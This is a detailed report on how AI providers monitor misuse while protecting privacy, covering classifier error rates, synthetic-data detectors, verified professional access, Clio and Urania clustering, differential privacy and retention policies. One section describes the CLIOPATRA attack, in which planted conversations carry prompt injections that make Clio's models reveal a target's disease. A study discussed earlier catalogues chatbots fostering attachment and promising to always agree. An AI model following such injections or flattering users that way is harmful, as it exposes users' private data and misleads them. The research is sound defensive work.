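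But one case in 1,000 is weak evidence. The number of lost cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 330, so the new version could be missing a third of all misuse. A silent test also can't show how attackers will respond, because they have no reason to rephrase when nothing is blocked.

When Anthropic corrected Fable 5's biology classifier in August, it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules. It then checked that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful material and on research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, which users can judge from their own experience. It gives no figure for how much harmful content now gets through, and users have no way to check that themselves.

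After release, the classifier's performance can drift as users change subject, the provider launches a new model or attackers find new wording. The provider can track the share of traffic flagged and the spread of scores without reading anything, but these statistics are a poor guide to misuse. If misuse doubled overnight in the running example, daily flags would rise by less than 1%, from 100,890 to 101,780. A news story about a disease outbreak could easily cause a bigger jump. To find out what caused a change, the provider needs fresh labels, which require more reading.

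### Building a detector without users' conversations

Synthetic conversations, written by language models, can replace some of the private ones. The Constitutional Classifiers were trained mostly on such text. A more recent Microsoft study, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), goes further by also leaving the user's messages out of the detector's input. Its goal was to monitor psychological harm, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. No classifier can detect such harm from a single message, because whether someone is harmed depends on their life and may become apparent only after many conversations.

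They looked instead for eight kinds of behaviour in the model's answers that could plausibly lead to harm. In four, the model claims to be conscious, to have feelings, to have a body or to have lived a human life. In the other four, it encourages attachment to itself, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises always to agree with the user, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

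For each behaviour, software turned a written definition into 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios. Several language models answered them. A judge model then labelled each answer three times for each of the eight behaviours, and the majority label was kept. This produced 47,062 answers and about 374,000 labels, of which 2.7% were positive. One human annotator checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

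Akpinar and colleagues compared simple classifiers, a language model acting as judge, and a cascade that sent the judge only what a linear classifier had flagged. They tested all three on human-labelled synthetic answers and on conversations from earlier research.

| | Linear classifier | Language-model judge | Cascade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic answers: precision | 76% | 80% | 86% |
| Synthetic answers: recall | 74% | 78% | 76% |
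| Conversations involving delusions: precision | 66% | 88% | 97% |
| Replika companion chats: precision | 38% | – | 76% |
| General chats: answers flagged | 3.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

The cascade had the best precision and needed 73% fewer calls to the judge on the synthetic test. On WildChat, the collection of general chats, it needed 97% fewer. These reductions are easier to trust than the flag rates in the last row, which are odd because a cascade that flags only what the judge confirms shouldn't flag more than the judge alone.

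In the Replika row, the linear classifier's precision was half what the synthetic test suggested, though the estimate rests on only 100 checked flags. Akpinar and colleagues had left role-play out of the training data, and people who use companion apps role-play a lot. The judge flagged 27% of Replika's answers for claiming a body, and 77% of those contained stage directions, such as a character giving a hug. The judge may have detected something the classifiers weren't trained on, or it may have mistaken fiction for literal claims. The synthetic data could not have revealed the problem, because role-play was missing from both the training and test sets.

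Synthetic examples of misuse may also be tidier or more explicit than criminals' real requests, because a language model writes them. The model that generates or labels the examples may refuse to handle the subject. In this project, GPT-5.4.2 didn't reliably return judgements about privacy violations, so another model had to label them. The designers also choose the share of harmful examples, so the data can't show how common misuse is. The 86% precision in the table comes from a test set chosen to include plenty of positives, and precision would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

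Still, the design shows how a provider could use synthetic answers and public research collections to validate a detector without routinely reading customers' conversations. Akpinar and colleagues warn that probabilities set on such data may be wrong for live traffic. They also recommend encrypting the results, limiting access to them and never using them to judge a particular user. Repeated detections may be more informative than a single one, which means little. In the conversations involving delusions, once a behaviour had appeared, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next answer.

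Scoring only answers is less promising for finding people who misuse a model. Privacy violations, the behaviour closest to misuse, were too rare in the conversations involving delusions to support a firm result. The privacy gain is partial because an answer often reveals what the user asked. A detector that ignores requests is also vulnerable to the code-word trick that led Anthropic to judge requests and answers together.

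### One question from two people

Suppose a nurse worried about a dosing error asks how much of a heart drug would kill an elderly patient, and a man who wants to poison his father types the same sentence. A classifier that has only the sentence must give both the same score, however well it is trained. If 10,000 nurses and carers ask this question for every poisoner who does, the chance that a given asker is a poisoner is about one in 10,000.

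Telling them apart would require other information, such as the nurse's job, her patient's chart, or the man's complaints about his father in an earlier conversation. All of that is private, and the chart is a third person's medical record. The service could ask why the user wants to know, but the poisoner could say he is a nurse. Anthropic prohibits any cybersecurity request with a stated malicious purpose, which is sensible but catches only people who disclose that purpose.

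The same problem arises in biology, where the stakes are higher. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. It adds that sophisticated attackers know this and disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

When a user's intent is unclear, the provider can decide whether to answer based on what the answer would let people do, without reading the user's history. Many reference books list the dose at which a common drug becomes dangerous, so refusing to state it would hinder nurses and barely slow a poisoner. Detailed help with a pathogen could contribute to thousands of deaths, so a provider may refuse it to everyone, even though honest vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool.

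### Verified access for professionals

To give such researchers access, providers now ask some users to prove who they are. In 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some users from its weapons classifiers after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate and secure. By September 2026, it was offering vetted users in security and the life sciences a separate product, Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Mythos is the same model as Fable, which anyone can use, but with different safeguards.

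Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) explains that the safeguards on the company's general models block most cybersecurity work, and that verified professionals can get three levels of access with fewer blocks. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* get stricter as the permitted work gets more dangerous. An individual can join the first level with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. The second level covers offensive testing and is open only to organisations, which must confirm that they carry out background checks. The third is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

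OpenAI follows a similar principle for security work. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) states that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members must pass a government ID check and bank-style know-your-customer checks. Since September 1, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey to log in, and those without one return to the standard level of access.

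For biology, OpenAI relies more on the applicant's organisation to vouch for users. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The organisation must name someone to watch for insider threats and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. A separate programme covers GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research. The model became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

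| Programme | Who can join | What they provide | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cyber, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business details, description of work | Data retention by default |
| Anthropic cyber, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of testing work | Also background checks and controlled devices |
| Anthropic cyber, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems | Also single sign-on and malware protection |
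| OpenAI cyber, individual members | Individuals | Government ID, know-your-customer checks | Hardware-backed passkey |
| OpenAI biology | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, research purpose | Approved uses only, 24-hour notice of misuse |

Verification helps because it changes the base rate. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for a working exploit, and ten of them are attackers. If 800 of the honest people and one attacker get verified, the verified group has one attacker in 801. Among the 199 who remain, nine are attackers, or 4.5% instead of 1%. A provider that refuses only this second group turns away 190 honest people instead of 990. Some of those 190 will lack the right documents or not want to hand them over.

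The programmes keep monitoring in place and add identity checks. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its cyber programme, except organisations that already have an exemption, and by default it also requires human review of automated flags. Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet support that review, so most Bedrock customers can't join. A security researcher previously identified by an email address and a payment card now has a name and passport on file, linked to stored conversations about how to break into computers. A small testing firm also has to send a redacted report, a work contract or a client reference, which may contain other people's information.

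Verifying someone's identity also doesn't establish their intent. A verified employee can turn against an employer, and a thief can steal a verified account, which would be worth more than an ordinary one. The passkeys, background checks and short-lived access keys are meant to reduce these risks, but they also make the programmes harder to join for anyone without an IT department. Anthropic aims to decide on first-level applications within two days and second-level applications within two weeks, but second-level decisions are currently taking longer because of demand.

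None of these programmes is designed for the nurse. Anthropic expects the revised biology classifier to give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks, but it doesn't ask them to prove their profession, so the poisoner also gets more help. A hospital could offer its own assistant and check staff logins itself. The provider would then know that a question came from a hospital without learning who asked it. If the nurse asks from home on her personal account, the provider can judge only the question itself.

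## Studying conversations in aggregate without reading them

Estimating how much misuse goes unflagged can mean reading tens of thousands of private conversations. In aggregate analysis, software does most of that reading and shows staff what groups of conversations have in common. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024. According to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

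### From conversations to clusters

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al.) describes a five-step process. Suppose Ruth Okafor, the island vet with the double charge, asks Claude to help her write a complaint.

Clio first extracts attributes of the conversation, called facets. Ordinary code can count the messages, while a language model answers questions such as what the user wants. The model may use at most two sentences and has instructions to omit names, places and other identifying details. For Ruth's conversation, it might write that the user wants help disputing a duplicate charge.

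Clio then turns this summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It uses the embeddings to cluster the conversations with a method called k-means, which places a chosen number of centres, k, among the embeddings and assigns each summary to the nearest one. The method then moves each centre to the average position of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Ruth's complaint should end up near other people's billing disputes, even if the wording differs. Anthropic keeps k secret because knowing it could help attackers work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

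Next, a stronger language model reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and 50 of the nearest ones outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters, often thousands of them, in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse as a tree or a map. For example, a cluster about disputed charges might sit under a broader heading such as consumer problems.

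Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. A person who spent one minute on each would need nearly 1,700 hours.

### Four layers of protection

Clio protects privacy at four points:

- The model that summarises each conversation leaves out private information.
- Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
- The model that describes each cluster has instructions to leave out private information again.
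- Another model audits the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Counting accounts as well as conversations matters because one talkative user could otherwise fill a cluster alone. The auditing model grades each description from 1 to 5 and passes those graded 3 or higher. A 3 means the description might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Anything that points to a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff, also counts as private.

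If one layer lets a private detail through, another can still remove it. If Ruth's summary mentioned a vet on an island, her cluster would still consist mostly of other people's billing disputes, so a model describing their common theme would be unlikely to mention vets.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, which is more relevant to finding misuse, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material and to overlap between categories such as conspiracy theories and fake medicine.

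The privacy test applied the auditing model to 5,000 real conversations at successive stages of processing. The model detected private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

That is a good result, but the last stage tests clusters, which are far fewer than conversations. If each cluster held 100 conversations, as in the cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would make only 50 clusters. By the earlier rule of 3 ÷ n, finding no private information in those clusters would still be compatible with a rate of up to 6%. The auditor was also a Claude model checking text that another Claude model had written. It classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but nobody in this test was trying to make the system leak private information.

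### The version that searches for misuse

The protections that hide Ruth would also hide a criminal, so for safety work Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the cluster audit, and staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio" and says that only a small number of authorised staff can view its results. The clean result of the privacy audit doesn't apply to this version. As with any other log, the limit on who has access is the main protection for users, although staff still read less raw text because they start from summaries.

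When a cluster looks suspicious, authorised reviewers open the conversations in it. Tamkin and colleagues give three examples of abuse found this way. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were automated and coordinated. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. The third involved accounts that resold access to Claude. Anthropic removed all of these accounts. Because Clio groups texts by meaning, it caught several attempts in formats that a search for matching strings would have missed.

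Clio is also useful when staff don't yet know what to look for. Anthropic ran it after Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, and also before that year's US elections. For the elections, a model picked out conversations related to US politics, and Clio clustered them for staff to review. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed broke its rules against general campaigning, such as writing campaign material.

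Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports a newer analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% of conversations contained requests that broke the company's election rules. If the second figure refers to the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations, which is so few that the true rate could plausibly be a third as high or more than twice as high.

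Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Clio would probably put the poisoner's question about a heart drug in a large cluster of questions about doses, most of them from nurses, patients and carers. The summary of his conversation would look like theirs, and the cluster's description would reflect their questions.

### Checking classifiers against clusters

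Clio can show where a classifier goes wrong without anyone reading a random sample of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5. For every cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, which means the ratings accounted for roughly half the variation in flag rates between clusters.

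The disagreements were more useful than the agreement. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with a CV, perhaps because the personal details in a CV make the request look like an attempt to track someone. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme content and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. A missed flag doesn't mean that the user got what they asked for, since the model may have refused.

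This comparison assumes that Claude's ratings are correct. On 200 conversations that staff also rated, the rank correlation between their ratings and Claude's was 0.84, which is high but leaves room for error. If Claude and the classifiers both fail to recognise a new kind of misuse, a cluster of such conversations will look harmless by both measures. Averaging also hides individual conversations, because one harmful question among 1,000 innocent ones barely changes a cluster's score.

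Cluster descriptions tend to exaggerate harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that Clio's prompts slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and that Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. For example, Claude may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find something wrong in all of them. The appendix recommends against using such clusters to measure how common a harm is.

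About 3% of conversations also don't clearly belong in the cluster that Clio assigns them to. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations labelled as fraud, that would be about 30, and their users may have done nothing suspicious. Anthropic does not automatically ban or restrict accounts based on a cluster, which protects those users from a wrongful ban. But the human review may involve reading their conversations.

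### Minimum group sizes

The reason for setting a minimum group size is that a fact about 50 people reveals little about any one of them. This protection fails if the group's description copies something that only one person wrote. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often this happens when summaries quote examples. The test used 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics, with unique strings such as email addresses and phone numbers planted in about 60% of the conversations. Software clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting representative messages.

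Descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings (96.2%) leaked at least one. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) leaked, because each description quoted only a few messages. The risk to an average user would therefore be fairly low, even though publishing the descriptions would expose somebody in almost every cluster.

Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and redacted anything that matched a list of patterns. No planted strings leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The absence of leaks is weaker evidence than it seems because the patterns included the format of the planted strings. Mehta didn't test the two defences separately, so the minimum cluster size may have contributed little. Clio avoids the main problem by writing new descriptions instead of quoting, but these can still include identifying details, such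 as that someone is a vet on an island and has twins.

When a table omits a group because it is too small, readers can sometimes work out its size by subtraction. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a table shows that 70% of 100 conversations had low frustration and 29% had medium. It omits the "high" category, which must contain the one remaining conversation. Anthropic counts such an inference as a privacy harm only if it helps someone learn something about an identifiable person or group.

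### Differential privacy

Minimum group sizes, redaction and audits depend on someone anticipating how information might leak. Differential privacy instead puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the published results, whatever a reader already knows.

Take two collections of conversations, D and D′, that are identical except that D includes one extra conversation, Ruth's. A method M adds randomness to its results before publishing them. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

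Pr[M(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in E] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) controls how far apart the two probabilities can be. At ε = 0 they would be equal, apart from δ, and the results would reveal nothing about Ruth. At ε = 1, one can be at most about 2.72 times the other. The number δ (delta) allows for a small chance of failure, such as one in 100,000.

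The simplest example is a noisy count. Suppose 212 conversations are about double charges. Before publishing the count, the provider adds a random whole number x, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x|). With ε = 1, the noise is zero about 46% of the time and between −3 and 3 about 97% of the time. A reader who sees 212 can't tell whether the true count was 212 with Ruth or 211 without her, but still learns roughly how common double charges are. If the true count were 2, the same noise would make the published number almost useless.

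### Summaries from noisy keywords

Tamkin and colleagues thought it difficult to give such a guarantee for Clio because it publishes rich descriptions in ordinary language. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google Research, presents a system that does give one. The model that writes the system's published descriptions never receives a conversation or a summary of one.

Urania first summarises and embeds each conversation, as Clio does. It then groups the conversations with a clustering method that adds noise when calculating the centres, so that no single conversation can noticeably move them. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds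 noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones. A model then writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The word list has to come from public data or another differentially private step, because an unusual word on it could identify someone. Each private step uses part of a total privacy budget, and the steps' ε values add up. Anything computed afterwards from the noisy results, including the final description, uses no more of the budget. Urania's main advantage over Clio is that its privacy proof doesn't depend on how well any language model follows instructions.

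Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio because Clio's code isn't public. They used a public collection of chats and measured how many of the simplified system's topics Urania also found.

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics found | Clusters published |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No noise | – | – | 91% | – |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72% | about 3,700 |
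| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46% | about 3,300 |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27% | – |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 8% | about 300 |

The descriptions also become vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under AI applications and open-source technology. A language model comparing the two systems' descriptions chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but both systems scored poorly on a separate scale from 1 to 5, averaging below 1.4. A fixed keyword list is especially limiting for safety work, because it may have no keyword for a new form of misuse.

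Liu and colleagues also tested whether the published descriptions revealed that a set of 100 conversations included one sensitive health conversation. The test had an AUC of 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With 200 runs per system, a gap that small could easily be chance, so the argument for Urania depends on its privacy proof.

### The limit on finding one misuser

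The guarantee that protects Ruth applies equally to a poisoner. Suppose an investigator has only the published results and wants to know whether a particular harmful conversation is in the data. Any test amounts to choosing a set E of results that will count as an alarm. The false-positive rate α is the chance of an alarm when the conversation is absent, or Pr[M(D′) is in E]. The test's power is the chance of an alarm when it is present, or Pr[M(D) is in E]. Substituting both into the definition gives

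power ≤ e^ε × α + δ.

With ε = 1, α = 1% and a negligible δ, the power is at most 2.72 × 1%, or about 2.7%. The investigator would miss at least 97 of every 100 such cases, whatever test they used and even if they knew every other conversation in the data. A flag from the earlier detector multiplied the odds of misuse by 90, but an alarm based on these results can multiply them by at most 2.72.

The ceiling rises quickly when several conversations belong to the same scheme. If D contains two extra conversations, removing them one at a time and applying the definition twice gives a ceiling of e^ε × (e^ε × α + δ) + δ. For k conversations, the main term becomes e^(kε) × α.

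| Conversations in the scheme | Highest possible power (ε = 1, α = 1%) |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 or more | almost no limit |

This property, called group privacy, explains why a large campaign can still show up. If 5,000 fraudulent accounts each sent one similar request, noise of about three either way would hardly change the size of their cluster. Detection still isn't guaranteed, because Urania would need to place a centre near those requests and have a suitable keyword on its list. At its strictest setting, it missed more than 90% of topics.

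Innocent people who use the service frequently lose protection in the same way. Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so a patient who discusses her illness in five conversations gets a much weaker guarantee than one who discusses it in only one. Protecting all of a user's conversations together would solve this, and Liu and colleagues list it as an open problem. That protection would also hide a campaign run from a single account, but not one spread over thousands of accounts.

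Even Urania's strictest setting is looser than this example. Its ε values for clustering, keywords, cluster sizes and the keyword list add up to 5. Since e⁵ is about 148, the formula puts almost no limit on a test with a 1% false-positive rate.

A provider can still find a lone poisoner in its own logs. The guarantee covers only what Urania releases, and an internal classifier can read the original text before Urania adds any noise. The 2.7% ceiling applies to someone who sees only the published results, such as an outside researcher or an employee without access to the logs, so differential privacy in a published study doesn't protect Ruth from the provider's own reviewers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Urania doesn't address the risks of collecting everyone's conversations in one place.

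### Planted conversations

Clio's layers have no such proof. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether they would withstand a deliberate attack. Kairouz also co-wrote the Urania paper.

In this scenario, the attacker wants to learn which disease a particular person has discussed with an AI model. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker also knows which models the system uses and the minimum cluster size, can add conversations to the data, and can read the published descriptions.

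The planted conversations resemble the target's, so Clio is likely to group them together. They also contain prompt injections meant to make Clio's models include the target's disease in the cluster's description. Clio publishes only clusters that reach a minimum size, a rule meant to hide individuals, so the attacker plants one conversation fewer than the minimum. If the minimum is 50, Clio drops a cluster of 49 planted conversations but publishes it if the target's conversation is added. When the cluster is published, the attacker knows that it contains the target's conversation. Since all the others are the attacker's own, the disease in the description must be hers.

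Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They mixed 1,000 public chats with artificial medical conversations from 100 invented patients and targeted one patient at a time. The attacker gave an answer only when a published description matched the patient and named a disease. The original Clio used Claude models, and the team also tried three other model families.

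| Models running Clio | Patients for whom the attacker gave an answer | Answers that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

A language model that guessed from age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22% of all patients. With Claude, the attack succeeded on fewer patients than guessing did, but the attacker knew which answers to trust. The often-quoted 65% figure comes from Qwen models, for which nobody had tuned Clio's prompts.

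The attack succeeds less often as the number of chats grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of patients exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues consider even 2% a serious breach because privacy should hold for everyone, including people with unusual conversations.

Random sampling, which these tests left out, is a bigger obstacle for the attacker. If a study samples 1% of conversations, the attacker would have to plant about 4,900 to get 49 into the sample on average, and the chance of getting exactly 49 would be about 6%. The target's conversation would have only a 1% chance of being included. The attacker could plant more to be sure of reaching the minimum, but the cluster would then appear with or without the target. The model would also read only 50 of the summaries to describe the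 cluster, so with 1,000 planted conversations in the sample, the target's summary would be among those 50 about 5% of the time.

Annamalai and colleagues left Clio's auditing model out of their main tests but later gave it 163 cluster descriptions that had exposed a patient's disease. It rejected none of them and gave more than half the top grade for privacy, with explanations that they contained no names and that the symptoms were generic. These grades are defensible by the auditor's own standard, since age, gender and a disease rarely identify anyone by themselves, but they do identify someone to an attacker who already knows the person's other details. Annamalai and colleagues argue that Clio's claim to preserve privacy should cover that case too.

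They also tried the attack on Urania, with the list of diseases as its keywords. With Claude models, 48% of the attacker's answers were correct at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Noise sometimes put a disease into a description when no patient in the cluster had it, so the attacker could no longer trust the descriptions. The formal guarantee provides almost no protection at such high values of ε, so the improvement came from how Urania works rather than from the guarantee.

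Other providers' systems may have similar weaknesses, although Annamalai and colleagues did not test them. OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use sorts conversations under fixed labels and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Fixed labels are unlikely to name a user's disease, but an attacker with 99 accounts could still bring a group with one other user up to the minimum.

### Opening the data to outside researchers

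Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic. The company replied promptly, questioning how feasible the scenario was but acknowledging the general risk. It said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive details in both kinds of summary and tighter limits on access to the system. The researchers doubt this will be enough without a formal guarantee, because filters miss some sensitive details and attackers can disguise what they extract. In one variant of the attack, the researchers made the leaking description read like an ordinary request for help with a research paper.

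In August 2026, Anthropic gave more people a reason to try such an attack by publishing data from a pilot with outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot, in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received the same data that was later published, which consisted of cluster descriptions and counts, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic staff reviewed every cluster beforehand and altered or removed fewer than 4% in each study, mostly because the descriptions showed how users had got around safeguards. Anthropic passes any clusters that reveal misuse to its Safeguards team, so a study that isn't about misuse can also lead to an investigation.

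The pilot also showed a drawback of not reading conversations. A badly worded question could sort them into misleading categories, and nobody could check the originals for this error. The groups first tested their questions on public chats, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. Staff removed one question's results from the Oxford study because they suspected that its wording had caused the model to misclassify conversations.

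Anthropic had a team at Imperial College London check the data before publication. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users or otherwise break the company's privacy rules, but did not succeed. However, it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach because the link didn't identify a person or small group, but the company plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

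The audit did not test attacks that use planted conversations, because the team worked only with finished results. In its appendix, Anthropic calls such an attack "possible, but so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic announces the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted text would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough cluster and get past automated and human review.

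In their revised paper, Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher in the programme, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design in advance. Anthropic's analysis considers outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who design malicious studies, but not people who could combine inside knowledge with planting. Annamalai and colleagues add that Clio's privacy now depends on it being impractical to insert huge numbers of conversations, although Anthropic's own reports describe fraudulent networks that routinely do so. The volume is therefore achievable, though the networks' operators wanted something worth far more to them than one person's diagnosis. Anthropic could test this by letting auditors plant conversations before a trial run and then try to recover the details of invented patients.

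## Who keeps conversations, who may read them, and what encryption changes

Clio and Urania limit what a study of many conversations reveals, but the conversations themselves stay in the company's logs. Authorised staff can open them, courts can demand them and thieves can steal them. A user's exposure depends largely on how long the company keeps the text and who can decrypt it.

### How long companies keep the text

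OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT chats until the user deletes them or they are removed under a workplace account's rules, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A deleted chat disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The company may keep it longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already removed the identifying details and unlinked the chat from the account.

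Temporary chats stay out of the user's history, and OpenAI doesn't train on them. But according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ*, the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A temporary chat is therefore hidden from someone who later uses the same laptop, but not necessarily from OpenAI.

The table gives the usual periods at four companies. Google's periods and Microsoft's consumer period are those of late 2025.

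| | Ordinary consumer chats | Business requests through an API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them | 30 days |
| Google | 18 months, adjustable | 55 days |
| Microsoft | 18 months | Up to 30 days |

Some customers can change these defaults. OpenAI lets qualifying organisations choose their retention period (*Business data privacy, security, and compliance*). Microsoft stores no requests or answers for applications it has approved for modified abuse monitoring, according to *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025). Since 2025, consumers who let Anthropic train on their chats have also agreed to storage for up to five years.

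Providers can keep flagged conversations much longer. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic may keep them for up to two years and the related classifier scores for up to seven. OpenAI sets no end date for material it reasonably needs to protect its services or other people from harm. When human reviewers read a Gemini chat, Google has kept it for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user deleted the original.

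A flag is weak evidence, so these long retention periods mostly affect innocent people. If a company used the detector from the first invented example and kept all flagged text for two years, eleven-twelfths of the archive would come from people who had done nothing wrong, unless the company deleted the text that reviewers cleared.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention is a contract term that OpenAI offers to approved API customers, along with a weaker option called Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep requests and answers out of the abuse-monitoring log. Zero data retention also overrides instructions from software to save a conversation. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that zero data retention has never covered consumer ChatGPT plans.

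Some features can't work without storage. If the clinic from the first section uploads a file of patient letters through OpenAI's file service, OpenAI may keep it until the clinic deletes it, regardless of the clinic's retention setting. The same goes for saved conversation threads and the data a customer uses to train its own version of a model. OpenAI also lists temporary copies, such as encrypted caches that last up to 24 hours on the machines running the model.

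OpenAI also scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, even under zero data retention, because US law requires it to report such material.

OpenAI can also withdraw the arrangement from a particular customer, for particular models, after written notice. Under Private Retention, it stores the customer's content encrypted on its own infrastructure, and staff may not read it unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content its classifiers flag and have people read it. A hospital that chose OpenAI because nobody at the company could read its requests would therefore want to know how much notice it gets.

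Under zero data retention, live classifiers still run, and the provider can count requests and see who pays for them. But it can't search across past requests, so Anthropic excludes its strongest models from the arrangement by default, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Customers with a temporary exemption may use that model under zero data retention only for their internal business applications.

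*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many companies declined to use Fable 5 because of that rule, and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, wouldn't run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

### Logs that the customer holds

OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer a way to search across requests while the customer keeps the text. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing on September 22, 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in November.

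In OpenAI's design, conversations are stored either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across them and raises alerts. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity.

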